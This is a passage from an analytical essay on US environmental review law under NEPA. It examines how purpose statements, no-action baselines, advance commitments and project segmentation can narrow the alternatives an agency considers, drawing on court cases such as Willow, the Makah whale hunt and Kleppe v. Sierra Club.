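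Trott (2009), dissenting in *National Parks and Conservation Assn v. Bureau of Land Management*, thought his colleagues had misunderstood a joint proposal. He acknowledged that Kaiser wanted to make money but argued that the public would benefit too. The Bureau would acquire habitat for the desert tortoise, a threatened species, in return for land that the mine had already damaged. Its EIS spent 12 pages on the shortage of landfill space in seven counties, without mentioning Kaiser's profits. Kaiser had applied 20 years earlier, and the project had cost more than $50 million. In a post for the Pacific Legal Foundation, *9th Circuit declines to rehear National Parks & Conservation Assoc. v. BLM*, attorney Middleton (2010) likewise described the exchange as meant to benefit both sides.

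Trott makes a good case that the landfill was worth building. But if the public need was as strong as those 12 pages suggested, the Bureau could have made that need the only purpose and compared Kaiser's site with the others. The landfill might well have been the best option. A practical way to test a purpose statement is to remove each goal in turn and see which excluded options then qualify. Without Kaiser's three goals, waste reduction and other sites qualify.

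### Whose goals the rules count

In July 2020, the Council on Environmental Quality told agencies reviewing an application to base the purpose and need on the applicant's goals and the agency's own authority. For these reviews, it also defined reasonable alternatives as ones that met the applicant's goals. It removed both provisions in April 2022, which gave agencies back more room to define the purpose around the public interest.

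The purpose-and-need test that Congress added to the statute in 2023 does not specify whether the purpose is the applicant's or the agency's. The 2026 bill replaces "proposal" with "proposed agency action", which on its face suggests the agency's. But in *Burlington*, Thomas started from the same distinction and still arrived at a goal that only Toledo could meet.

With the Council's rules gone, more depends on each agency's own procedures. The Kaiser ruling shows that these can decide a case. The wording does not guarantee anything, though. The Corps' rules at the time of *Simmons* told it to use independent judgement and consider both the applicant's and the public's perspective, and it accepted Marion's single reservoir regardless. (For wetland permits the Corps also uses a related concept, the "overall project purpose".)

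### A second filter at Willow

An agency can write a broad purpose and still exclude options by applying a narrower test later. This happened with Willow, ConocoPhillips's proposed oil project in Alaska's National Petroleum Reserve. The Bureau of Land Management first approved it in 2020. A district court cancelled the approval the next year, partly because the Bureau had assumed that the company had a right to extract all the oil it could from its leases.

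The Bureau then rewrote the project's purpose, which was now to let oil reach the market while giving "maximum protection" to important surface resources such as wildlife habitat. But when the Bureau screened possible designs, it kept only those that would "fully develop" the field, meaning that they would not leave behind an amount of oil worth developing on its own. It dropped option 43, which would have removed two drilling sites, and option 44, which would have kept all infrastructure out of a special area around Teshekpuk Lake that is important for caribou and migratory birds.

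In 2023 the Bureau approved a version of the project that removed two of the five proposed drilling sites. It later conceded in court that this version did not fully develop the field. It had rejected option 43, which also removed two sites (not necessarily the same two), for the same reason. The EIS had not analysed the exact version the Bureau approved.

In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bureau of Land Management*, Nelson (2025) examined the Bureau's three reasons for the test. The first was a regulation that requires companies to submit plans for full development. Nelson rejected this reason because the regulation governs what a company must propose and does not limit what the Bureau may study. He also rejected the second reason, the purpose statement, because a project with fewer drilling sites could still produce oil and would protect more of the surface.

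He accepted the third. The Bureau expected that if it approved a smaller project, the company would come back later for the remaining oil, and the public would see the effects one part at a time. NEPA lawyers call this segmentation. Insisting on full development meant one study would cover everything likely to happen.

This is a good reason to study full development but a weaker one for studying nothing else. The Bureau could have analysed a smaller project and added the effects of a likely second application. The environmental groups had asked for something close to this in their comments, requesting an option with less than full development and a clear account of the project's true scope. Nelson was also applying a forgiving standard, citing the Supreme Court's instruction in *Seven County* that review of alternatives must be at its "most deferential".

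The Bureau still lost on one point because it had not explained why its final choice could depart from its own test. E&E News' *9th Circuit allows Willow project to proceed but gives the agency homework* quotes Nelson's view that some procedural errors could be serious but "this one is not". The court sent the decision back for an explanation and left the approval in force. Judge Gabriel Sanchez dissented from that remedy. He thought the Bureau had never given a reasoned explanation for the full-development test, and he would have cancelled the approval.

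The Bureau scaled Willow back despite the screening, which is awkward for both sides. But the screening kept the public from seeing a full comparison with options 43 and 44 before the Bureau decided how much to shrink the project.

### The case for accepting the applicant's goals

The argument for deferring to the applicant is stronger than it may look from these cases. An agency reviewing an application usually cannot make anyone build something else. The FAA could not order Burlington to stay in Fort Wayne, so a long study of a hub there might have described something nobody would build. The applicant also tends to know its business better than a federal official does, and has its own money at stake.

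Thomas's worry about generality is also serious. Burlington's goal could be defined as a hub in Toledo, a hub in the Midwest, or moving parcels overnight, and the last definition might require the FAA to study lorries. No fact determines which level is correct, and a judge who chooses one after the EIS is finished can delay the applicant by several years. The Ninth Circuit, which ruled against Kaiser, does not always impose its own choice. In *City of Los Angeles v. FAA* (2023), it upheld the FAA's purpose statement and range of alternatives for another airport project.

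But an option can still be relevant even if the agency cannot order it. The agency can refuse the application, and whether refusing is wise depends on what the applicant would do next. Buckley made this point about Fort Wayne, and the bridge is a clear example of it.

Suppose the official refuses the marsh bridge (50). With probability *p* the town then proposes the three-lane bridge on the old site (70), and otherwise it keeps the present bridge (30). Refusing is worth 70*p* + 30(1 − *p*), which is more than 50 if *p* is above 50%. If the town would propose the repair-and-buses option (80) instead, *p* only has to be above 40%. Counting the harm from the delay would raise both thresholds. An official who has never heard of the other options will value refusal at 30 and approve the marsh bridge.

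The case for deference depends a good deal on whether the applicant would walk away. Sometimes it would, and then studying its rejected options will not help the official much. But an applicant has an incentive to say it would walk away even when it wouldn't. Burlington told the FAA that it had no viable alternative weeks after telling Fort Wayne that it might need one. The FAA could have started checking that claim by asking for the consultants' report, and would not have needed a full design for every other site.

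A reasonable middle position is to accept the applicant's ultimate goal but test its claims about how to reach it. Marion wants water, so the Corps should check whether supplying it requires a new lake. Likewise, the official should check whether the town needs four lanes to shorten its queues. This approach does not resolve the Toledo case, because the city wanted the hub itself. Buckley answered that a federal agency should take a national view, in which it matters little which city gets the jobs. That seems right for an agency whose mandate is to encourage cargo hubs in general, but it would be less persuasive if Congress had told the FAA to help struggling cities.

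The same approach helps with the town's third purpose statement. The town can legitimately value keeping the crossing open during construction, but the official can weigh two years of detours against the loss of a marsh only if the old-site bridge stays in the comparison.

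## What counts as doing nothing

The town has not usually been able to exclude the option of leaving everything as it is, however it words its purpose statement. Agencies have traditionally had to analyse keeping the old two-lane bridge, even though it does not provide the four lanes the statement calls for. The official might choose this option, and the agency also uses it as the baseline, the future against which it measures the effects of the other options.

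Somebody still has to describe that future. A project's effect is the harm in the world with the project minus the harm in the world without it. Suppose the riverside will suffer 100 units of environmental harm by 2045 if the town builds the marsh bridge. How much of that the bridge causes depends on what would have happened otherwise:

| Future without the bridge | Harm with the bridge | Harm without it | Effect of the bridge |
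|---|---|---|---|
| The marsh stays much as it is | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| A developer drains most of the marsh anyway | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Everything happens as if the bridge were there | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An official who thinks a faster crossing is worth 40 units of harm would refuse the bridge in the first row and approve it in the second. The forecast in the second row may have been made in good faith, because some marshes are about to be drained. But if the town builds the bridge, nobody will see what would have happened without it, so a mistake in the baseline is much harder to catch afterwards than a mistake about the bridge's effects.

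### Two official meanings

Agencies were unsure from early on what "no action" meant. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), it has two meanings. For a proposed project, such as a new road, it means the project does not go ahead. For an update to a plan already in effect, such as a land management plan, it means continuing present management. The Council thought imagining no management at all would be "a useless academic exercise".

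The second meaning puts existing harm into the baseline. If a plan lets ranchers graze 10,000 cattle on public land and the agency proposes 11,000, it counts only the effects of the additional 1,000 and leaves out whatever the first 10,000 do to the streams. The Council also expected agencies to study less intensive plans. A plan for 5,000 cattle would show how much the streams could recover, but only if someone includes it among the alternatives.

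The Council also wanted agencies to count what other people would predictably do after a refusal. If blocking a railway to a facility would lead to a new road with heavy lorry traffic, the no-action alternative should include that traffic. This is sensible, but it requires the agency to predict other people's behaviour, which the applicant often knows more about than the agency does.

The Council has since withdrawn the memorandum, but the problems it dealt with remain. The withdrawal was apparently part of a batch that the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026) dates to 29 June 2026.

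### A forecast with the road already in it

The Monroe Connector was a planned toll road, about 20 miles long, south-east of Charlotte, North Carolina. Its opponents worried that a fast road towards the city would cause sprawl by making it easier to live further out. The state and federal highway agencies compared growth with the road ("build") and without it ("no build") and found little difference.

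The agencies had taken the "no build" figures from the regional planning organisation, which distributed expected growth across small zones according to several factors. These included travel time to jobs, which the planners had calculated using a future road network that included the Connector. The agencies were therefore largely comparing two futures with the road, a situation similar to the last row of the table.

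Critics suspected that the forecasts assumed the road would be built, and asked about it during the review. The agencies incorrectly replied that they did not. In *North Carolina Wildlife Federation v. North Carolina Department of Transportation* (2012), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that the agencies had violated NEPA by failing to disclose the assumption and giving the public incorrect information about it.

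The agencies redid the study and again found that the road would add little growth. The same court accepted the new version in 2016, and the road opened in 2018. The effect may have been small, but the first study could not have established that, because its method would have biased the result towards "little difference" for any road, however much sprawl it caused.

The Ninth Circuit had accepted similar circular reasoning in 1997, in a case Mandelker describes. The city of Carmel, California, had challenged a freeway planned for a nearby canyon. The court held that the freeway would not cause any development that officials had not accounted for, because they had already planned the area's land use on the assumption that it would be completed. In that case the assumption was at least disclosed, which matters to a judge checking whether the agency misled anyone. Disclosure helps less if an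 official wants to know how much growth the freeway would cause, because that growth is missing from the calculated difference between building and not building, whether or not the assumption is disclosed.

### Coal that somebody else would dig

An agency can also find that its action has no effect by assuming that others would otherwise cause the same harm. The Bureau of Land Management did this when it offered four leases covering about two billion tons of coal in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The leases would extend two mines that produced around a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau accepted that burning the coal would release carbon dioxide, but concluded that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference to national emissions because power stations would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere.

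In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit rejected the Bureau's assumption that if it did not lease the coal, other mines would supply the same amount. The Bureau had no evidence for this, and the court thought it contradicted basic supply and demand. Taking that much cheap coal off the market should raise the price, and power companies would then burn less of it. The court told the Bureau to redo the analysis but did not cancel the leases.

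The Bureau was right to consider replacement, as the Council's lorries example implies. Assuming that none of the coal would be replaced would have been as unrealistic as assuming that all of it would be. The study needed to estimate the replacement rate. Suppose that for every 100 tons the Bureau refuses to lease, power companies buy 80 tons from other mines, replace 10 with gas that emits half as much carbon, and replace the last 10 with wind power or lower demand, which add no carbon. Emissions without the leases then equal those from 80 + 5 = 85 tons of coal, so the leases add the carbon from 15 tons. In this example, assuming perfect substitution would be 85% right, but on two billion tons it would miss the carbon from 300 million tons of coal.

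Newer procedures may make this kind of assumption harder to see. Beveridge & Diamond's *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison* (2025), a law firm's table of the new rules, shows that the Council's model text and the main agencies' versions exclude from "effects" anything that would occur regardless of the proposed action. Taken literally, this only restates the subtraction. But an agency that assumed perfect substitution could use it to leave the emissions out of the study, leaving no calculation to challenge.

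### A dam that is already there

Either of the Council's two meanings of "no action" could apply to relicensing a dam. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses non-federal hydroelectric dams, usually for 30 to 50 years, and the owner must then apply for a new licence. An application looks like a proposed project, so "no action" might mean no dam. But the dam is already running, so "no action" might equally mean continuing present management.

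Suppose a dammed river supports 2,000 salmon and would support 10,000 without the dam. The dam's owner, applying for a new licence, offers to build a fish ladder that would raise the number to 2,500. The new licence would mean 500 more salmon than the river has now, but 7,500 fewer than it would have without the dam.

*American Rivers v. FERC*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1999 and amended in 2000, concerned a hydroelectric project that had been running for decades on Oregon's McKenzie River. Conservation groups wanted the Commission to compare the project's effects with the river as it was before the dams. The court upheld the Commission's use of existing conditions as the baseline, finding that neither NEPA nor the Federal Power Act required it to reconstruct the river's earlier conditions.

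There are good reasons for that result. If the Commission literally does nothing when a licence expires, the dam keeps operating on annual licences under the old terms. Refusing a licence would not restore the old river either, because someone would still have to remove the dam and deal with the silt behind it. There may also be no records of how many fish the river had before the dam.

Still, relicensing may be the only time in a generation when the government decides whether a dam should go on operating. Some of the harm is in the past, but the dam will also block fish in every year of the new licence, and the existing-conditions baseline treats both as given. The best solution is probably to study removal as an alternative, whatever the baseline is. The Commission has the power to choose removal, and did so in 1997 when it refused a new licence for the Edwards Dam in Maine and ordered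 the owner to remove the dam.

The D.C. Circuit brought past harm back in another way. In a 2018 case, also called *American Rivers v. FERC*, it cancelled a licence for dams on the Coosa River in Alabama, partly because the Commission had paid too little attention to the damage the dams had already done. A small extra loss matters more to a fish population that is nearly gone. That argument relied on the duty to study cumulative effects, the combined effects of past, present and future actions. The new procedures in Beveridge & Diamond's table no longer treat cumulative effects as a separate category, so the argument may be harder to make now.

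### The harms of not acting

The clause Congress added in 2023 requires agencies to analyze "any negative environmental impacts" of not going ahead with a project. An impact statement can have 50 pages on what a bridge does to a marsh and one sentence on the cars that idle at the old crossing every morning. Leaving a dry forest unthinned may lead to a worse fire, and refusing a solar farm may keep a gas plant running. Treating those harms as zero makes the project look worse than it is, and the clause can correct this bias. The Council's 1981 advice already covered much of what the clause requires, but agencies could ignore it more easily than a statute.

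The trouble is that doing nothing can also have benefits, and the clause does not mention them. Most are the reverse of the project's harms (the marsh survives), which the agency has to report elsewhere in the statement. But some are not, because the environment may be changing on its own. Here are two versions of the marsh:

| | Acres today | Acres in 2045, no bridge | Acres in 2045, with bridge | Loss measured from today | Loss due to the bridge |
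|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh recovering from old drainage | 100 | 120 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Marsh drying out | 100 | 60 | 55 | 45 | 5 |

If the marsh is recovering, an agency that measures from today and lists only the harms of not building will report a loss of 10 acres. It will leave out the other 20 acres because they are a benefit of leaving the marsh alone. The amendment does not prohibit agencies from reporting such benefits, so whether it corrects a bias or creates one depends on whether they treat "negative" as the minimum they must report or as a limit on what they report.

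Agencies already differ on which effects of no action to analyze. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the Department of Transportation's 2025 procedures call for both the beneficial and the negative effects, while those of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Department of Energy require only the negative ones. The marsh bridge would need highway money from the Department of Transportation and a wetland permit from the Corps, so the two agencies could describe the same untouched marsh under different rules. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* repeats the statute's clause almost word for word, with "adverse" in place of "negative".

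The Department of the Interior, which includes the Bureau of Land Management, has gone further. Its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that the department's handbook now encourages a no-action alternative but does not require one, even in a full environmental impact statement. The department reasons that a statement already describes effects as changes to the "prevailing circumstances". The statute's phrase "in the case of a no action alternative" leaves some room for making the alternative optional, since it can be read as "if there is one".

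Using prevailing circumstances as the baseline works when nothing else is changing. Otherwise, prevailing circumstances belong in the "acres today" column and the no-action alternative belongs in the column next to it. The department seems aware of the distinction, since it says a no-action alternative is often useful for comparing a proposal with "the future without the Federal action". Dropping the no-action alternative does not always favour the applicant. If the marsh is drying out, a comparison with today's acreage attributes a loss of 45 acres to the bridge, which causes only five.

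Agencies could also treat third parties inconsistently. The Council's chairman, Katherine Scarlett (2025), in *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, told agencies that NEPA does not require them to analyse the effects of separate projects that a third party would have to start. Yet many harms of not acting come from third parties, like the company that would run the gas plant. An agency could count that plant against refusing a solar farm, but leave out the oil wells that a new railway would serve. It ought to apply the same rule to the effects of acting and of not acting.

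### When the approver may not choose it

In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality wanted a no-action analysis even where a court or Congress had ordered the agency to act. Under its current template, however, NEPA does not apply if a statute leaves an agency no discretion to act on environmental factors. That leaves cases in which the agency must act but can decide how.

For an official in that position, the baseline cannot change which option does less harm. If option A leads to 100 units of harm and option B to 95, B is better by five units whatever would have happened otherwise. The baseline only changes how large that difference looks. If taking no action would lead to 90 units, the options add 10 and 5, and B seems to halve the damage. If taking no action would lead to 20, they add 80 and 75, and B seems only slightly better. The official would do better to ignore these proportions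 and ask how much the five units matter, so the no-action figure does little to help her choose.

The analysis can still show the official and the public how much harm comes from the order to act. The Council wanted Congress and the President to have that information because they could change the order. The benefit is slow and uncertain, since it depends on someone reading the statement and being willing to reopen the law.

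The better reason to keep the analysis of the no-action alternative is that the official may be wrong about what she is allowed to do, as the Bureau of Land Management was about ConocoPhillips's rights at Willow. An applicant has good reason to encourage her to believe she cannot refuse. If the agency accepts this at the outset and leaves out the no-action alternative, the official will have no description of what refusal would achieve, and less reason to ask a lawyer whether she could refuse.

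## When the choice is made before the analysis

An official can also lose the power to refuse by promising her support in advance. Suppose the federal highway official signs an agreement in March to support the marsh bridge, and the environmental study starts in June. The study could cover all five options fairly and still change nothing, because she would have to break the agreement to choose anything but the bridge.

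Lawyers call it predetermination when an agency commits to an outcome before the environmental analysis is complete. Courts have accepted since the early 1970s that officials need not be "subjectively impartial". An agency can name a preferred alternative before it finishes the study, but it may not bind itself to that alternative. It is hard to tell when a preference has become a commitment.

### The Makah whale hunt

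The Makah, a tribe on the coast of Washington State, hunted whales for about 1,500 years and kept the right to do so in an 1855 treaty. They stopped in the 1920s, after commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. When the government took the gray whale off the endangered species list in 1994, the tribe asked for help in getting a quota of up to five whales a year from the International Whaling Commission. The dates in the Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) matter more than anything else in the case:

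| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signs an agreement to propose a quota for the tribe |
| June 1996 | The United States makes the proposal, then withdraws it for lack of votes |
| June 1997 | A lawyer for opponents complains that there has been no environmental study |
| August 1997 | NOAA publishes a draft EA |
| 13 October 1997 | NOAA signs a second, similar agreement |
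| 17 October 1997 | NOAA issues the final EA and finds no significant impact |
| 18 October 1997 | The Commission meets, and approves a quota |

Judge Stephen Trott wrote for the majority that NOAA had committed itself in March 1996 to supporting the Makah Tribe. If the EA had found significant harm, the agency would have had to do a full EIS and might have had to break its contract. NOAA could have made the contract conditional on the EA's findings, but it didn't. The EA listed "whether to support the Makah Tribe" as a decision still to be made, though the agency had settled it more than a year earlier.

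Trott thought the environmental assessment was probably slanted, though he did not identify a mistake in it. He told the agencies to suspend the agreement and start the review again, and put the burden on them to prove that the next study was objective. He also limited the ruling to its "unusual facts", so that agencies could go on supporting proposals before studying them.

By then hunters had killed a whale, in May 1999, according to *Makah whale hunts illegal*, a 2003 opinion piece in The Seattle Times. An official quoted in ICT's *Court of Appeals suspends Makah whaling* said it was "hard to go back and change the timing" of something that had already happened. The government did a new EA and approved the hunt again, but the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Anderson v. Evans* that it should have prepared a full EIS. The government eventually prepared one and approved a hunt in 2024. The litigation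 led to much more analysis and a long delay, but the government still supported the hunt.

### A finding with a due date

In the Tenth Circuit's *Davis v. Mineta* (2002), the commitment was in a consultant's contract. Several cities near Salt Lake City wanted a five-lane road that would cut through a park and cross the Jordan River on a new bridge. One of them, Sandy, hired an engineering firm to write the environmental assessment. The contract required the firm to distribute the assessment by 25 October 1999, and to have the Federal Highway Administration sign and distribute a finding of no significant impact by 25 February 2000. So before the firm had finished the study, it had promised its client that a federal agency would make a favourable decision based on it.

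A deadline alone would have been harmless. The contract could have asked for a recommendation by February, whichever way it went.

The federal agency had not signed the contract, so the court had to decide whether the firm's bias had affected the agency. The minutes of a meeting held before the agency formally received the EA record a discussion of when to issue the finding. In a later memo, the agency asked for the finding, already written, to be removed before the document was made public. The defendants' lawyers had warned that the EA fully analysed only two options, building the road and not building it. The agency agreed with many of their criticisms but did not fix the problems.

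The state said that stopping the road would cost it money. The court replied that the state had "jumped the gun" by signing contracts in anticipation of approval, and was largely responsible for its own losses.

A consultant's ordinary self-interest is much harder to use as grounds for a challenge. In 1998 the same court rejected a challenge to a Colorado highway study prepared by a contractor with a possible conflict of interest. According to ELR's digest of *Associations Working for Aurora's Residential Env't v. Colorado Dep't of Transp* (1998), the state had supervised the contractor closely, and the contract gave it no enforceable promise of future work, though a firm can hope for more work without one.

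### Whether judges may read the e-mails

In *Forest Guardians v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2010), the Tenth Circuit drew a strict test from these cases. The Fish and Wildlife Service wanted to release captive-bred falcons in New Mexico under a rule that gave them less protection than wild ones. A conservation group said the Service had promised this outcome to the Peregrine Fund, which bred the birds. One of the Service's biologists had written that the rule was "a done deal".

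The group lost. The court held that predetermination occurs only when an agency "irreversibly and irretrievably commits itself" to a plan that depends on the analysis coming out a certain way. Neither the biologist nor the Peregrine Fund employee who wrote that the Service had "promised" the rule could commit the Service to anything. The Service and the Fund did have a grant agreement, but it only allowed the grant to grow if the Service adopted the rule. If it didn't, the Fund would continue its research and breeding.

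The court did at least read the messages. In a 2005 case, the Fourth Circuit had refused to look at internal Navy e-mails, saying that judges should generally stick to the EIS. It worried that officials would otherwise stop writing things down or speaking frankly, and it doubted that an agency of many people has a single intention. It also expected a decision made in advance to leave gaps in the analysis.

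That last expectation fits *Davis*, where the EA was visibly thin, better than *Metcalf*, where, as the Tenth Circuit pointed out, nothing on the face of the whaling EA revealed the commitment. The court thought its strict test would protect frank debate, since an e-mail counts only if it reflects a commitment by someone able to bind the agency. A public statement can count for the same reason. A federal court in Wyoming had relied on a press conference where an assistant secretary of the Interior announced, before the study was finished, a firm commitment to ban snowmobiles from Yellowstone.

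Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, agreed with the result in *Forest Guardians* but thought the Tenth Circuit still hadn't settled whether judges could look at evidence beyond the EA. The group would have lost either way.

### Commitments that nobody signs

Most commitments are less convenient for a plaintiff than a signed contract. Suppose the town pays for drawings of the marsh bridge, then buys land on the new line, then hires a contractor. At each stage, switching to another option means paying for something twice and waiting longer. In the official's scores, the effect might look like this:

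| Stage reached | Points lost by switching | Options that still beat the marsh bridge (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing drawn | 0 | Repair and buses (80), three-lane bridge (70), old-site four-lane bridge (60) |
| Marsh drawings finished | 12 | Repair and buses (68), three-lane bridge (58) |
| Land bought | 24 | Repair and buses (56) |
| Contractor hired | 35 | None |

If the purpose statement has already excluded everything except four-lane bridges, the drawings alone are enough to decide the matter.

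This can happen even if the official is unbiased. The money has already been spent, and on these numbers she is right to approve the marsh bridge once the town has hired its contractor. But a court would probably see a commitment only in the last row, and perhaps not even there if the town could cancel. The Ninth Circuit has since said that its cases focus on committing natural resources, "not necessarily the agency's financial resources", so spending on drawings is a weak basis for a claim.

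Courts usually don't treat political promises as predetermining the outcome, either. Utah's governor announced plans for a new highway in July 1996, and the state and its contractors began drafting the EIS shortly afterwards. The road would fill 114 acres of wetland. When it was challenged, the Tenth Circuit (2002) found no preordained result. A governor can legally abandon a road he has announced, but his highway department would find it hard to recommend that.

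Agencies can also draft agreements to get around the rule. The Tenth Circuit upheld a series of agreements between the Air Force and the German defence ministry because the parties had either signed them after the environmental review or delayed their effect until it was over. Delaying an agreement's effect has some value, since the agency can back out without breaching a contract, but it doesn't make backing out any less embarrassing.

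### The rule on keeping alternatives open

A separate rule used to address part of this problem. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Part 1506--Other Requirements of NEPA* (1978) barred any action on a proposal before the record of decision if the action would harm the environment or "limit the choice of reasonable alternatives". Later wording, reproduced by CustomsMobile, applied the same limits to reviews that end in a finding of no significant impact. If an agency learned that an applicant was about to break the rule, it had to warn the applicant and could go to court or use its permitting powers to stop the action.

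This test was more useful than predetermination for the situations in the middle rows of the table, because a challenger had to prove only that some step would narrow the options, not that the agency had bound itself. Buying land on the new line might have counted as such a step, but drawings would not, because the rule let applicants prepare the plans and designs they needed for an application.

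The rule also covered programmes made up of many projects. While a programme was under review, an agency could go ahead with a major project inside it only if the project was justified independently, had its own review and would not prejudice the wider decision. In the version reproduced in FindLaw's *Limitations on actions during NEPA process*, a project prejudiced that decision if it tended to "determine subsequent development or limit alternatives".

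These provisions ended with the rest of the Council's rules in April 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Council advised agencies to keep following their existing practices while they wrote new procedures, and several replaced theirs that July. Whether the prohibition still applies now depends on the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Limitations on actions* still forbids the Commission from limiting the choice of reasonable alternatives during a review, and it also addresses applicants' actions.

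The predetermination cases are more secure, though not entirely so. Trott took much of his timing argument from the Council's regulations, so an agency's lawyers could say that *Metcalf* has lost its basis. The better answer is in the statute, which, according to Hart, requires an EIS to cover any irreversible commitments of resources "that would be involved" if the agency went ahead. That wording makes little sense if the agency has already made those commitments.

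### Studying a plan before having one

Critics of the doctrine think it recognizes a commitment too late. By the time a lawyer has drafted a contract, an official has usually spent months defending the plan in meetings and telling allies to expect it. The trial judge in *Metcalf*, who ruled for the government, nonetheless noted that the longer officials worked with the tribe towards whaling, the greater the pressure to achieve it. In *Davis*, the court quoted another court's remark that "a bureaucratic steam roller, once started" is difficult to stop.

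Judge Andrew Kleinfeld's dissent in *Metcalf* is the best reply I know of to this argument, and it accepts most of the psychology. He argued that the agency of course wanted the hunt before it wrote the EA, or it would not have bothered to write one. An agency has to form a proposal before it can study one. The whaling EA and its supporting papers ran to 200 single-spaced pages, and Kleinfeld saw no point in paying for them while the Commission seemed likely to say no, which he compared to booking the hall and the band before the couple is engaged.

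He also denied that the agreement was irreversible. The tribe could not hunt until the agency took further regulatory steps, and the agency could have changed its mind before then. He expected that if courts punished officials for putting their preferences in writing, officials would move them into "the land of winks and nods" and choose report-writers they could rely on to agree.

Kleinfeld did not expect an EA or EIS to change the minds of the people who had started a project. He thought it was valuable mostly for its effect on everyone else, because it ends the agency's monopoly on information, gives opponents something to organise around, and may persuade Congress or whoever else must approve the plan.

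This works well when the proposer and the approver are different people. The town can be committed to its bridge as long as the federal official is still free to refuse. It works less well for the whale hunt, where NOAA was both helping the tribe get its quota and regulating the hunt. Outsiders could still object, and in 1996 a House committee unanimously opposed the proposal and the Commission's members would not pass it. But this happened before any EA existed, so it is not much evidence for the value of a late EA.

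His point about cost is fair, but he assumes the only choice is between a 200-page document and nothing. NOAA wrote an internal report on the merits of the tribe's request in 1995, before it signed anything. It could have published a short comparison of the main options then and postponed the expensive research until the Commission looked likely to agree.

### Recent disputes and the problem of a remedy

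In October 2026, a court again had to weigh officials' statements against the president's, this time over President Trump's plan to redevelop East Potomac, a public golf course in Washington. The government had cut down 430 trees there with less than a day's notice. NPR's *A judge halted D.C. golf course renovations* (2026) reports that officials told the court there was no final plan for the renovation, contradicting the president's posts from that morning. Judge Ana Reyes said she could not "disbelieve the president's clear, repeated statements" that a major overhaul would begin soon, according to Law360's *Judge Halts Tree Removal, Says She Can't 'Disbelieve' Trump*. She issued a preliminary order protecting the trees. Sneed's *Judge halts Trump plan to redevelop Washington, DC, golf course* (2026) reports that a November order stopped the renovation and kept the course open.

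These were not predetermination rulings like *Metcalf*, but they illustrate a difficulty for such claims. An agency that says it has decided nothing is hard to sue because challengers normally have to wait for a final decision, and the trees may be gone by then.

Judges have an easier time when the analysis itself is missing. In December 2025 a federal court in Montana cancelled approvals for a forest project near Yellowstone because the Forest Service had put off working out where the treatments would go until after approval. The court could do this without proof of what the agency privately intended. ArentFox Schiff's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* describes the ruling as a reminder that agencies cannot postpone required reviews.

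If a court finds predetermination, it can order a new study, but the same agency will write it. A 2026 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cites a new record of decision on two earlier oil and gas lease sales in the Gulf of Mexico, which the government issued "to Reaffirm Decisions". That title does not show whether the agency honestly reconsidered them.

Kleinfeld would have ordered no new study unless someone found an error in the old one. The Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* proposes a related limit for all NEPA lawsuits, requiring challengers to show that a procedural mistake probably changed the outcome. That is sensible for screening out trivial errors, but it works badly for predetermination, because stronger evidence that an agency had made up its mind makes it easier for the agency to argue that a proper study would have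 made no difference. Under a fairer test, courts would ask what the agency might have done if it had had the study before it made the promise, though that would be very hard to prove.

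## Splitting a project so that broader alternatives disappear

A proposer can also commit an approver gradually, by dividing one project into parts and getting each part approved separately. The Bureau of Land Management said it wanted to avoid this kind of segmentation at Willow. Even if each review is honest and thorough, nobody compares the whole project with other ways of doing the same job.

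Suppose a state wants a new road between two cities, with a forest halfway. It builds the west section first, then the east section, then the middle. The alternatives for each section are other routes for that section. Once the first two sections stop at opposite edges of the forest, the only sensible route for the third runs straight through it. In points, with environmental harm counted as a cost, the three decisions might look like this:

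| Section | Added benefit | Added cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| East | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Middle | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| Whole road | 100 | 120 | −20 |

The official is right to approve the middle section, because the state has already paid for the other two. But the two cities would have been better off without the road, and no study ever compared building it with not building it.

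The west section loses 30 points on its own, so its study must contain an error. Most likely it counted the traffic on the finished road as a benefit but only the first section as a cost. Checking whether each section would be worth building without the rest, a test courts call independent utility, would have caught this. If every section passes, the whole road must also be better than building nothing, because the net gains add up.

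The test can still miss a better alternative. If each of the three sections gained 5 points, the new road would gain 15, but widening the old road along its whole length might have gained 50. Each study compares routes for one section of the new road, so widening the old one might not appear in any of them.

Splitting can also lead to a lighter review. If each of three sections fills 20 acres of wetland, the agency may decide that each effect is minor and stop at an environmental assessment (EA), when the combined 60 acres would have called for a full environmental impact statement (EIS).

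### Proposals pending at the same time

In the 1970s environmental groups wanted a single EIS on coal mining in the Northern Great Plains, an area of 90,000 square miles in four states. The Interior Department had studied individual mines, a group of projects in the Powder River Basin and its national leasing programme, but not the region as a whole. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the groups because nobody had proposed a regional plan. Without one, the Court said, it was impossible to predict how much mining there would be or to analyse alternatives to it.

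The Court conceded that when several proposals with combined effects on a region are pending before an agency at once, the agency must consider those effects together, because otherwise it cannot compare different courses of action. Later challengers rely on this concession. But the Court largely let agencies decide which proposals are related closely enough to be studied together. It also said that an agency could approve one project and then treat it as part of the existing environment when studying the rest, since approving one mine did not commit the government to approving another.

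That makes sense for mines. According to the government, few mines in the region were within 50 miles of each other, and a mine can sell coal whether or not the next one opens. It works less well for the forest road, where the first two sections are much of the reason for building the third. The state also decides when to propose each section, so it can make sure no two are ever pending together.

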